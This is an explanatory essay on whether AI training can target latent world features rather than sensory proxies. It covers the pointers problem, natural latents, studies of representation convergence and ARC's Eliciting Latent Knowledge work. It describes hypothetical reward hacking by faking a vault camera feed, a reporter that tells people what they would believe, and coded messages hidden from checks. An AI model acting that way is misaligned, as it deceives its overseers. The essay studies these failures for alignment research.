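# Can AI training target latent features of the world rather than sensory proxies?

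## What does it mean for a goal to be about the world rather than about observations?

Machine-learning systems learn from signals that a computer can calculate, such as a score in a game, a label on an image or a person's rating of an answer. People usually want these systems to help make something true in the world, and the signal only indicates whether it is true. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, have written about this gap between the signal and the goal under several names since at least 2011. One is the pointers problem, a name that the alignment researcher John Wentworth borrowed from Abram Demski when he restated the problem in 2020.

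A world-model is the internal representation that a person or an AI uses to predict what will happen. The person or AI observes a few of the quantities in it directly, such as the brightness of a pixel, and has to infer many others, called latent variables, such as whether there is a cat behind the sofa. A proxy is an observable signal that someone uses in place of the thing they want.

### A diamond in a vault

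*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, whose sensors and actuators an AI operates to protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot follow the AI's more complicated plans. The AI relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera stream and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record. People judge some of these predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video would get a good verdict.

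Suppose the search finds two plans (the figures are illustrative). The first guards the diamond and keeps it with probability 0.8, and the camera shows the truth either way. The second loses the diamond and feeds the camera a fake picture of it. Each plan scores 1 if the diamond appears on camera and 0 if it does not.

| Plan | Expected reward from the camera | Expected score on the actual goal |
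|---|---|---|
| Guard the diamond | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fake the camera feed | 1 | 0 |

A search that maximises the camera reward picks the fake feed. The predictor correctly forecast what the camera would show, and as Christiano and colleagues point out, it could hardly have done so without representing the tampering internally. The AI's world-model probably already represents what the owner cares about as a latent variable, but the reward doesn't take that variable as an input.

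More cameras help only up to a point, because any reward calculated from observations alone must give the same value to two situations that produce the same observations. Extra sensors make such pairs rarer, but a plan that fools every sensor still gets full reward. Christiano and colleagues also think it is unnecessarily dangerous to be in the position of adding sensor after sensor to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

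### Wentworth's argument

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that the instruction to care about the diamond and not the picture is much harder to make precise than it sounds, because the things people care about are parts of their own world-models.

He uses a standard setting in which a person has a causal model, a network of variables X with arrows from causes to effects, and chooses actions A to maximise E[u(X) | do(A)], the expected value of a utility function u if the person performs those actions. Most of the variables are latent. A person's eyes register light, and the person uses the model to infer trees, cars and other people's moods from it. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video. Since u takes latent variables as inputs, what a person values depends on things the person never observes.

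The person also doesn't value their own estimate of those things, E[u], which is only a guess at u. Someone may hope that a man who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out whether he is. A forged letter from him would raise the estimate but have no effect on whether the hope is fulfilled. Wentworth opens with an example in which an AI shows people pictures from possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. Mass killings in a remote country seldom appear in the pictures, and then mostly as news footage. People give a low rank to the worlds where they see this footage, so the AI may conclude that they prefer killings that stay out of the news.

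Some latent variables correspond to nothing outside the model. For example, a person may want ghosts to actually be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI that tries to help has nothing to act on, and it is unclear what "actually satisfying" the wish would mean. Wentworth calls talk of actually satisfying such a wish a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input.

Other variables are never computed. Nobody can store a full model of the Earth in their head, so Wentworth assumes that people store something like a program that generates pieces of the model when they are needed, which programmers call lazy evaluation. Values can work the same way. If u is a sum f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, the person need only compare f(X₃) under each option. The happiness of a stranger in Mumbai can be one of the terms even if the person never thinks about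 it. This is a problem for any AI meant to learn values by watching behaviour, because it can't learn about a term from choices that don't affect it.

Even unlimited data may not settle a variable's value. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth imagines customers paying someone to etch a few names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque at the last minute, the customers may never find out, but they still haven't got what they paid for.

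The pointers problem is to specify which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world-model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to turn that correspondence into an objective for an AI. A latent variable feels to the person like a pointer to a real thing, but it may not correspond to anything outside their model.

Letting people rank the AI's possible actions directly may not solve this, because they would have to use their own models of the world. Those models may be too slow to trace an action's consequences, may be wrong, or may have no place for the action at all, as a premodern thinker's model had no place for genetic engineering. The post's central dilemma is that an AI that plans with the human world-model will predict badly wherever that model is wrong, but if it plans with a better model of its own, that model may lack the inputs the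 human utility function needs.

The second half of the dilemma has little force for some variables. Wentworth grants that "tree" names a pattern that recurs all over the Earth and helps anyone who notices it make predictions, so even an alien with very different concepts could recognise it. Much of what people care about may be like this, which is the hope behind his work on natural abstractions. But in 2020 he had no general method for telling variables like "tree" from variables like "ghost".

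### Earlier statements of the problem

An earlier paper, de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), described much the same problem inside a single agent. An ontology is the set of basic things and properties that a world-model uses to describe the world. De Blanc's agent knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. When it adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all, it faces an ontological crisis because its goal no longer clearly refers to anything. A goal defined over sensory inputs would survive any change of theory, but de Blanc found such goals unsatisfactory because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the environment that the builders care about.

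De Blanc instead proposed translating states of the new ontology O₁ into states of the old ontology O₀ with a map φ, then scoring them with the original utility function U. He chose φ, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model could simulate the other as closely as possible, both in how states change and in what the sensors register. In his test, an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor with four locations learns that there are five. The best of ten runs matched the new right end to the old one and split the new middle location about evenly between the two old inner ones, so the agent kept its goal. The test was easy because the agent can see when it stands at an end, which means its goal was never really latent. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies.

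The institute that published his paper later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which made the question part of its research programme. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) called the problem ontology identification and asked how anyone, given goals in one ontology, can locate that ontology inside a world-model. They too used diamond as the test case, because it is crisply defined in terms of atoms. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, describes an imaginary diamond-making agent that can consider only universes made of classical atoms. When this agent sees evidence for quantum physics, it concludes that it lives in a classical universe where a gigantic computer is simulating quantum physics, and it tries to maximise diamond in the universe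 outside the simulation. A practical system would meet the problem as soon as it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds, long before it discovered new physics.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda (Taylor et al., 2016), discusses a problem closer to the vault example. It distinguishes environmental goals, such as having a sandwich in a room, from sensory goals, such as having sensors register one. It also sketches a way to specify the environmental goal. Designers put a real sandwich in the room and record the state G that the AI's world-model assigns to that moment. They then compress states with some function c and score any state s by its closeness to G: U(s) = −‖c(s) − c(G)‖. Whether this works depends on c. If c keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, a photograph of a sandwich scores badly, because moving the camera would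 expose it. But the AI might plug its inputs into a virtual world it has built, where the sandwich passes every later test. To address this, the agenda suggests a c whose value can change only slowly. Just before the AI plugs itself in, it could still discover that there is no sandwich, so that state lies far from G, and a slow c would keep the virtual state far from G too. The agenda leaves this as an idea worth exploring.

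Demski, who has also worked at MIRI, discussed environmental goals in three posts titled "Stable Pointers to Value", which he collected with others in *Alternate Alignment Ideas* (2019). The second, *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), uses the example of a system meant to build bridges. A video of a bridge can fool a classifier that looks at camera images, so Demski considers a system that first learns a world-model purely by predicting, then trains its classifier on the states of that model. This system can reject a trick that wasn't in the examples because the trick builds no bridge. It can also relearn the classifier whenever its world-model changes, which deals with de Blanc's crisis. But people labelled the examples, so the hypothesis "what humans labelled as bridge-building" fits them at least as well as the intended one. More examples can't separate the two, because people label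 those too. Demski tentatively suggested having people judge the hypotheses directly, for instance on imaginary worlds that contain no labellers. They would then have to understand the AI's learned models, which he considered a large problem of its own.

### Whose beliefs should the AI use?

Demski endorsed Wentworth's post when it appeared, but in a comment he resisted the search for a general translation between models. He argued that an AI that learns a person's utility function perfectly but plans with its own beliefs is not obviously serving that person. If it believes the moon is made of blue cheese, the person has no reason to trust its plans. Demski thought the AI should also use the person's prior, meaning the beliefs the person holds before seeing the evidence. He argued that this loses nothing, because an AI with the person's prior would trust a machine-learned model in exactly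 the cases where the person would. He recognised that the proposal sounds bad, given the state of most human beliefs, but he meant the prior people would endorse on reflection, not one a program could extract from their behaviour. People cope when they discover that something they valued isn't part of the real world, and an AI should learn which ways of coping they endorse.

Wentworth answered that a general method for matching variables probably exists, provided it is allowed to return an error when there is no match. An error is much less harmful than a wrong match, and he expected errors to be rare in practice. He agreed that those cases would require something like Demski's reflection. They still disagree about ordinary cases, where Wentworth would rely on the translation and Demski would continue to ask what the person endorses.

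Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, uses depression as an example. People talk about it as one hidden condition, although many psychologists think it is a cluster of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose people could not understand the cluster, and an AI understood it but had no variable for "depression". The AI should not try to convince people that depression has gone, and it would help them less if it used their cruder model. Demski's test is whether, according to people's own model, the AI's estimate correlates with the true value of the variable. Testing for correlation with people's estimate instead would let an AI pass by fooling them. People can believe that an eminent psychiatrist judges depression better than they do, and they could come to believe the same of an AI.

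He also revised the ghost example, which had confused readers who wondered why someone wouldn't just stop worrying about ghosts if there are none. In the hard case, a person's honesty, diligence and family loyalty all rest on pleasing ancestral ghosts, and they would not trust their own reaction to learning that there are none. A commenter under Demski's post objected that few minds are like this, since most of a person's values don't depend on any single variable and would survive its loss. That seems right about ghosts, but it is less reassuring about "person" or "happiness", because much more depends on those concepts.

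In a review of Wentworth's post, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, judged the problem important but not very new, because it is de Blanc's crisis with a person and an AI in place of one agent's old and new models. She thought the post neglected learning, since a person has a range of hypotheses about the world and their utility function has to apply to all of them. Her formalism starts with a deliberately loose ontological model, which consists of a set of states S₀, rules of change that leave many probabilities unspecified, and a reward function r on the states. Each hypothesis has its own, richer set of states S and a map ι from S to S₀ that respects those rules, and the reward of a state s is r(ι(s)). De Blanc also composed a utility function with a map between models, but he searched for the map after the crisis had occurred, whereas Kosoy admits a hypothesis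 only if it comes with a map. The ontological model can never change, so it has to be loose enough at the start to accommodate whatever the world turns out to be.

Like Demski, she would give the AI the person's prior along with their values. The AI could still do better than the person because it would have different sensors and actions, including the use of a programmable computer. She left open what such an agent can learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations. This question matters for the vault, where "the diamond is safe" and "the feed is fake" can predict exactly the same video frames but imply different rewards.

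### Finding a variable and caring about it

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments on Wentworth's post that finding the right variable would be the hard part. He argued that an advanced AI will probably understand very well what people mean by English words, so a sentence would be enough to specify the variable. The remaining problem is making the AI care about it, which Ngo proposed calling the motivation problem. He imagined a human and an alien who talk about happiness until they share the concept completely, but the alien still doesn't care whether humans are happy. This problem has little in common with that of a child who believes in ghosts.

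Wentworth replied that a variable can exist inside an AI without anyone knowing which one it is, and that people need to know this to build a feedback signal around it. Suppose training has made an AI maximise how often a button is pressed, and someone promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design whose side effects the person notices only after pressing the button. Wentworth counted specifying the target as part of the pointers problem, and getting an AI to follow the specification as a separate problem.

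Ngo's distinction between finding and caring is useful, and Wentworth's reply splits finding into two questions. The first is whether an AI's world-model contains anything that matches "the diamond is safe"; the natural abstractions hypothesis gives a reason to expect that it often will. The second is whether people can locate that match or train the AI to report it. ARC has concentrated on this second question, and described its problem as closely related to ontology identification. Even if people found the variable, training would still have to make the AI pursue the diamond rather than a picture of it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, maintains that nobody knows how to do this.

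## Do AI systems form concepts that match human ones?

Wentworth's *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, everything about the system that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second is that learners with many different internal designs arrive at roughly the same summaries. The third is that these summaries are the concepts people think and talk with.

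Wentworth's usual example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules amplifies any uncertainty about their velocities, so after a short time even a superintelligence could predict the gas's behavior only from its total energy, its volume and the number of molecules. A human, an alien and an AI would all need those three numbers, because the physics of the gas determines which quantities are useful for prediction. The hope is that the world also determines concepts such as "tree" and "diamond", though less neatly.

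If AI systems do form concepts that match human ones, designers could search a trained network for a concept they already have, which is easier than translating between two unrelated models. They would still face Ngo's motivation problem. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research agenda, describes building an AI around a concept found in its world-model as "far from a sufficient plan" for safe superintelligence. Designers might also find the wrong concept. A world-model that contains "good" probably also contains "looks good but isn't", since that concept is useful too.

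### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have tried to say precisely which latent variables two minds should share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start with observations divided into parts X₁, …, Xₙ and call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: the parts are independent of one another once Λ is known, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
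- Redundancy: dropping any one part loses no information about Λ, so P(Λ | all parts) = P(Λ | all parts except Xⱼ) for every j.

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and someone flips it 1,000 times and splits the results into the first 500 and the last 500. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one half by seeing the other, so the bias mediates between them. The bias is also approximately redundant, because either half alone is enough to estimate it to within about 0.02, which is one standard error, √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500). The result of the 17th flip is not redundant, because someone who has seen only the last 500 flips can do no better than guess heads, and will be right 70% of the time.

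The theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same observations. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, possibly with random noise added, whichever latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. For example, if Alice tracks the coin's bias, Bob might track the bias plus a record of the first 500 flips. His latent contains more information than hers, but it still determines the bias.

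The proof is easiest to follow with two parts. Bob's latent mediates between them, so it must contain everything they have in common. That includes Alice's latent, because each part reveals it. For the converse, Bob may choose a record of every part except one as his latent, since such a record always mediates. Alice's latent is a function of that record only if the missing part adds no information about her latent. Any part could be the missing one, so her latent must be redundant.

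The theorem requires Alice and Bob to already make the same predictions about the observations. They must also divide the observations into the same parts, and each must have a latent that fully explains how the parts are related. Agreement on predictions is a strong assumption when people want the AI because it predicts better than they do. The agents may disagree about other observations, so the theorem could still cover ordinary objects that people predict well. It helps least in the SmartVault's hard cases, where the AI foresees consequences that its owner can't. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists, and many sets of observations have none. ARC plans for the worst case, in which the AI's ontology doesn't match any human one.

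### Criticisms of the programme

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formally proved several of Wentworth's earlier results and then criticised the programme. They objected that the theorems dealt with infinite limits, while real abstractions are about finite systems. They also objected that the definitions depended on the choice of variables and that the theory didn't cover how a mind would encode an abstraction. They found it worrying that there had been no major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis.

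Wentworth accepted the points about infinite limits and encoding. He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that because physics is local, there is a preferred way to divide the universe into parts. One critic wasn't persuaded, replying that physicists often describe a set of particles by their centre of mass and the distances from it, which is reasonable even though it mixes faraway parts together. Wentworth had run a few simple experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits, but thought it was too early for large ones because he was still working out what to measure.

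Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, had arrived at a similar idea independently and wanted it to work. He tried to apply one of Wentworth's theorems to the concept of a window and found that the theorem needed infinitely many variables, but there are only finitely many windows. He also suspected that the approach was circular, because if "window" means whatever one can infer about a window from all the other windows, one must already know which things are windows.

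The 2025 theorem answers the first complaint because it holds for any finite number of parts and comes with error bounds. In one example, Alice and Bob each flip a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and note which side came up more often, and the error is at most about 0.12 bits. Wentworth responds to the circularity objection, which other readers have also raised, by comparing concepts to the output of clustering algorithms. These algorithms define each cluster by its members and the members by their cluster, yet usually allow only a few solutions. That seems a fair answer, although someone still has to choose which properties the algorithm uses.

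A more serious difficulty is that many concepts don't show up in the individual parts. No single atom reveals whether it belongs to a dog or a cat. Requiring that the latent be identifiable from every part would exclude "dog", while requiring only that it remain identifiable after any single part is dropped is much too lenient, because a person can recognise a dog when most of it is hidden. Wentworth and Lorell are looking for a condition in between, but the obvious candidates fail.

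*A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, complains that the two of them keep returning to gases, dogs, coins and teacups, and connect these examples only loosely to the mathematics. They rarely discuss "friendship" or "goodness", although much of the alignment debate concerns such concepts. The post proposes a standard list of test cases, ranging from a particular ball to monogamy and consciousness. One reader suggested adding "chair", because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that a person can sit on them.

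Wentworth had already conceded part of this. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, he calls natural latents a major foothold and reports that his main effort has moved to finding the next one. The theory describes which information has to travel between the parts of a system, but it covers much less about how to represent that information or what laws the high-level variables obey. By his account, it is wide open how structure in the world ends up inside a trained network. His plan also has separate steps for finding a good target among an AI's concepts and for redirecting the AI towards it. A commenter doubted that the first step would work for "love" or "humor", which may be natural only to minds built like human ones.

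### Do separately trained networks converge?

Other researchers have tested whether different learners arrive at the same summaries, mostly by comparing networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow, whatever kind of data they learn from. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then measured how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets of internal activations. The overlap with vision models was greater for more capable language models.

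The agreement between vision and language models was never high, and later tests suggest it is coarser than it first appeared. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 0.135 for one pair of models on this task, which means that an average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. When they searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. With so many candidates, a vision model can match a picture of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. Pairs of models that process the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. As the collection grew, agreement between vision and language models held steady only when the comparison covered the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Both kinds of model therefore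 group cars together, but they differ in which cars they place closest to each other.

Some of the original trend also came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that wider and deeper networks can score as more similar even when they are unrelated, in part because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. After a correction based on randomly shuffled pairs, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Networks can also resemble each other simply because they share an architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on a common measure of overall similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612.

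More capable language models do seem to agree more with vision models when the captions are good. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model. The correlation between a language model's score on a general-knowledge exam and its agreement with the vision model was 0.46 for short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 for detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length. The best agreement scores between vision and language models were above 0.3, well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

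Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, offer an explanation for the partial agreement. They studied networks that learn to give similar internal codes to two related inputs, and so keep what the inputs have in common. They proved that such networks, trained separately on images and on text, learn the same code up to a rotation if each pair of inputs consists of two observations of the same scene, such as two captions of one photograph. The proof assumes an idealised world in which every observation fully determines the scene. Language models instead learn from the beginning and continuation of a single document, which share word choice as well as subject, so some of what they learn is about the text rather than the world. The experiments fit this explanation. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of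 captions, scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, while a language model with 72 billion scored 0.154.

A similarity score doesn't show that a network uses the structure being measured. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested for use by changing networks' activations. For each word, they computed the direction in a network's activations that most increases its tendency to output that word. Using 1,446 words, they fitted a rotation from the directions in a text-only language model to those in a model that also processes images. They then rotated the text model's direction from "dog" to "elephant", which they had kept out of the fitting, and added it to the other model's activations for a photo of a dog. The model identified the animal as an elephant. Rotated directions also worked in image classifiers that had never processed text. This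 is stronger evidence than neighbour counts, but people chose the classifiers' 1,000 categories, so the networks may not have found those concepts unaided.

### Accurate predictions and incoherent maps

Two networks could also agree with each other and both misrepresent the world. Board games allow a cleaner test because researchers know the true state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model to predict the next move in the game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to identify what was on each square, and the best ones were wrong on about 2% of squares. When the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit it. The network had therefore inferred a latent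 variable, the state of the board, from moves alone and used it to predict the next move.

A model can represent a human concept in a form researchers don't expect, which makes the concept hard to find. In a model trained on Othello games, simple linear probes had done badly at telling black pieces from white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that they work well if the pieces are labelled "mine" and "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move. The company Goodfire met a similar problem with a model that predicts video of a car in a valley. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, the model represents the car's position along a curve in its activations. Moving the activations along the curve moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, but moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve produced garbled images.

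Good predictions don't guarantee that a model has formed the concept at all. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always proposed legal turns, but they often treated two routes ending at the same junction differently, even though both should allow the same continuations. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' output included streets that don't exist, and the models navigated worse when forced to take detours. In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and other colleagues trained a model to predict the orbits of planets. The model predicted orbits well, but when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces, the results didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

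These results are compatible with the Othello work. Li's team trained its model on random legal games, which cover far more positions than skilled play, and Vafa's team also found more coherent maps in models trained on random routes. A network seems more likely to learn the real state when shortcuts fail on its training data. The vault's predictor may therefore forecast ordinary days correctly without having a single variable for whether the diamond is there.

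### Comparisons with people

Networks that agree with one another may not share people's concepts, and how closely they match people depends heavily on the concept. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) compares the colours that people and vision-language models associate with words. The best models often matched people on foods, animals and plants, and even showed the human bias towards remembering bananas and pumpkins as more vivid than they are. They diverged sharply from people on "danger", "hope" and "feminism".

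*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, May 2026) also found that language models differ from people on abstract words. The researchers asked 21 models to list properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, as people had done in an earlier experiment, and sorted the answers into four groups: sensation and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and word associations. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer feelings and inner states. The best model's profile correlated with the human one at about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, so AI systems can evidently converge on something other than the human concept.

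The gap was much smaller when the researchers asked the models directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion or morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. Listing properties measures what comes up first, while rating measures what a model can retrieve when asked. Retrieval matters more for pointing, so the study seems fairly encouraging.

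Models also draw the boundaries of familiar categories in odd places, which is less encouraging. Rane, Lake and Griffiths (2026), in *Investigating Concept Alignment Using Implausible Category Members*, asked models and people questions such as "Is an olive a vehicle?", which training data are unlikely to answer. Some models classified "words" as vehicles or clothing, and some classified things that aren't weapons as weapons. A search for plans will explore unusual cases like these, so two concepts that agree on every typical example may still diverge when an AI optimises for one of them.

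### Can text alone give meaning?

A well-known argument holds that language models couldn't have human concepts. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which lies outside language. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn this relation. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts to reply in place of one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to make from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world.

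Piantadosi and Hill replied in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts, and that a learner can pick up those relations from text. The recent experiments give this view considerable support. Murphy and Brostow's text-only model had never processed a picture, but its direction for "elephant" worked in a network that had. Bender and Koller could answer that the researchers supplied the missing connection themselves when they fitted the rotation on matched words.

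That answer is harder to give for a test that uses no matched examples. In this test, researchers align a language model with a vision model using only the geometry of their internal representations, then use the alignment to classify images into 100 categories. Balestriero and LeCun report that language models with up to 8 billion parameters put the right category among their top five guesses up to 56% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. Their own text model reached 64%, but its training used information about which captions described the same image, so it learned from more than pure form. Patterns in text therefore contain a lot of information about which words go with which things, and the strong version of the octopus argument looks wrong about concrete nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues' results fit a weaker version, in which text is a poor way to learn concepts that people tie to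 feelings and bodily experience.

The argument also applies only to systems trained solely on text. Many current models train on images as well, and the SmartVault's AI could connect "diamond" to what its camera records.

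## Can a model be trained to report what it knows rather than what people would believe?

If the SmartVault's predictor has a variable that matches "the diamond is safe", the vault's owner would like to ask the predictor about the diamond and get a truthful answer. ARC calls this task eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano and colleagues limit it to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, and to cases where the model clearly has the information. The task is hard because people can check the answers only when they already know what happened.

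### Two reporters with the same score

The predictor first infers what is happening in the vault and then produces the video. Designers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. They train the reporter on scenes that people fully understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will answer just as truthfully about scenes that people don't understand.

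Christiano and colleagues analyse this plan with a simplified predictor that uses a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The person uses a different Bayes net. The predictor's net might record what is at every point in space, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and converts the result into a value of the person's variable. Another, the human simulator, takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and computes what a person would conclude from them.

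Both reporters answer every training question correctly, because people understand those scenes. But if a robber swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond has gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe. They get the same training score, so the training data doesn't favour the direct translator. If people mislabel even a few scenes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes.

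### The builder and the breaker

ARC studied the problem on paper, as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible world, including the predictor's inner workings, in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The builder must then either change the method or show that this world is implausible. The breaker's example counts only if the model understands the question and has the information to answer it correctly, but still gives a plainly wrong answer.

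A single such example, however unlikely, is enough to reject a method. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They could also test many ideas on paper in the time one experiment takes. But the game also rejects methods that might work well in practice. For example, they thought it plausible at first sight that simple training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter.

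The builder's early proposals improve the labels. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels the scene. If the camera has 100 software flaws and the operator exploits the ninth, the observer may check three others and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gets the label wrong. But a reporter could imitate a more careful person who checks all 100 flaws, and it would match the operator's labels while still missing an attack that relies on facts about transistors that no human knows.

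AI assistants could teach people those facts, and ARC assumes for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest. The breaker replies that this teaching may take too much computation, because ARC wants a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, may need less computation to find useful patterns than the assistants need to help people understand them. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. A reporter could then imitate the best-informed people possible within ARC's computation limit and fail on anything beyond their understanding.

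A more speculative approach is to search for the change to people's own world-model that would let them predict best, then have them label scenes using the improved model. This could run into MIRI's ontology identification problem again, because the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People would then predict the video very well but have no obvious way to label anything else.

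### Penalties on how a reporter works

Better labels alone didn't separate the two reporters, so ARC looked for differences in how they compute their answers. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary between the predictor's variables and the human's. A penalty on complexity might therefore favour the translator. But the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, while the predictor can keep growing, and the dictionary may have to grow with it. If the predictor represents a room in terms of fields, and a person thinks about the people in it, the dictionary has to pass through atoms, molecules and solid objects, and could end up more complicated than the model of human reasoning.

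A penalty on computation time faces a similar objection, since a translator may have to read a huge number of variables to answer one question. But the translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning, whereas a human simulator has to do its own. Christiano and colleagues found this approach more promising, and they couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would be hard enough to make imitating a person slower than translating.

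Another penalty applies to reporters that depend on later steps in the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the video last, while the facts about the diamond should be available earlier. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond permanently and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, it follows that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will steal it. A reporter can answer earlier by saying "safe" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so, and the penalty would favour this reporter over an honest one.

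The builder can also compare answers across scenes. A human simulator might report tampering in one scene and deny it in a nearly identical scene where the tampering is hidden. ARC suspected that a bad reporter could easily learn to pass such checks, but called its argument "very far from watertight". Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

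### The 2022 contest

ARC then invited outsiders to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) required a winning method to survive every counterexample already published. ARC advised entrants that better data probably couldn't solve the problem, and that the training score would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to *ELK prize results* (2022).

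Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Honest answers contain information about the vault that a human simulator's answers lack. But a reporter could also pass information to the second AI in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check. To prevent this, some proposals restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent. ARC replied that the observations still leave many details open, including whether any tampering occurred, and that a reporter could encode information in its answers about those details.

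Other entrants proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, and adapting the reporter at every step. Direct translation may be easiest when the predictor is simple, and small changes from there might keep the reporter honest. ARC considers this close to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a system made honest early in training will stay honest. The breaker answers that a predictor may start to use a fundamentally different way of predicting, at first only slightly. The reporter would then need an entirely new translation for that part, and adding a simulation of a person may be simpler. Such a reporter could answer honestly about some matters and repeat human mistakes about others.

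ARC was surprised by the quality of the entries and learned some new tricks and counterexamples, but most entries explored approaches it had already considered. This overlap suggests that ARC hadn't missed an easy answer.

### From reporters to explanations

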